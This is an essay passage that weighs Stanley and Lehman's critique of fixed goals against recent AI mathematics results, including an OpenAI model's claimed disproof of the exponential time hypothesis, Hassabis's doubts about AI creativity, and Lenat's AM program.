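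### Are goals the problem, or new ideas?

Stanley and Lehman blame the fixed goal rather than who judges progress towards it. Automatic searches that aimed for the Picbreeder skull failed to produce it, which supports their view. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested seem to have made the same mistake. They set out to write a publishable paper and dropped their boldest ideas as soon as the first small experiments failed to support them.

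The October release is the obvious counterexample. The model received 4,000 fixed goals and apparently reached hundreds of them. According to thezvi, it was told that it was supposed to solve a problem even if the problem was open.

A narrower version of Stanley and Lehman's view could still be right. The model didn't have to build every step itself, because it had learned from centuries of mathematics that people had developed for other reasons. Some of that mathematics may have supplied every step a proof needed. A fixed goal is much less misleading when the necessary pieces already exist, and it may become misleading again once a system has used them up. We can't settle this from the release, partly because OpenAI hasn't published the thousands of problems on which the model failed, though Sutherland has asked it to.

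Their alternative is to follow whatever is new and interesting, which needs a judge even more than pursuing a fixed goal does. A proof checker can confirm that a model has reached a stated goal, but not that a crescent-shaped blob is worth keeping.

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, thinks current systems lack the creativity to form new concepts. He has contrasted finding a brilliant move in Go, which AlphaGo did, with inventing a game as good as Go, which no system has done. If he is right, faster judges wouldn't help much, because the systems wouldn't produce new concepts for them to find.

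Recent results make this harder to maintain, though they don't refute it. In October, OpenAI announced that a model had disproved the exponential time hypothesis, a widely held assumption about how quickly computers can solve certain problems. Thore Husfeldt of the IT University of Copenhagen said it was as if somebody had lit up an entire subfield, according to TechRadar's *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't slow science paper blitz*. Nobody had independently verified the proof at the time. People had already stated the hypothesis, so the model didn't have to come up with the question. *The Shepherds Release the Flock* describes the Yang–Mills material as having few new ideas.

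The best objection to Hassabis comes from a much older case, Lenat's program AM. AM came up with the concept of numbers that have more divisors than any smaller number. The concept was good, though not new to mathematics, and Lenat nearly dismissed it. If one of the 722 manuscripts contains a new concept as good as that, it may be in a paper that nobody has managed to read.
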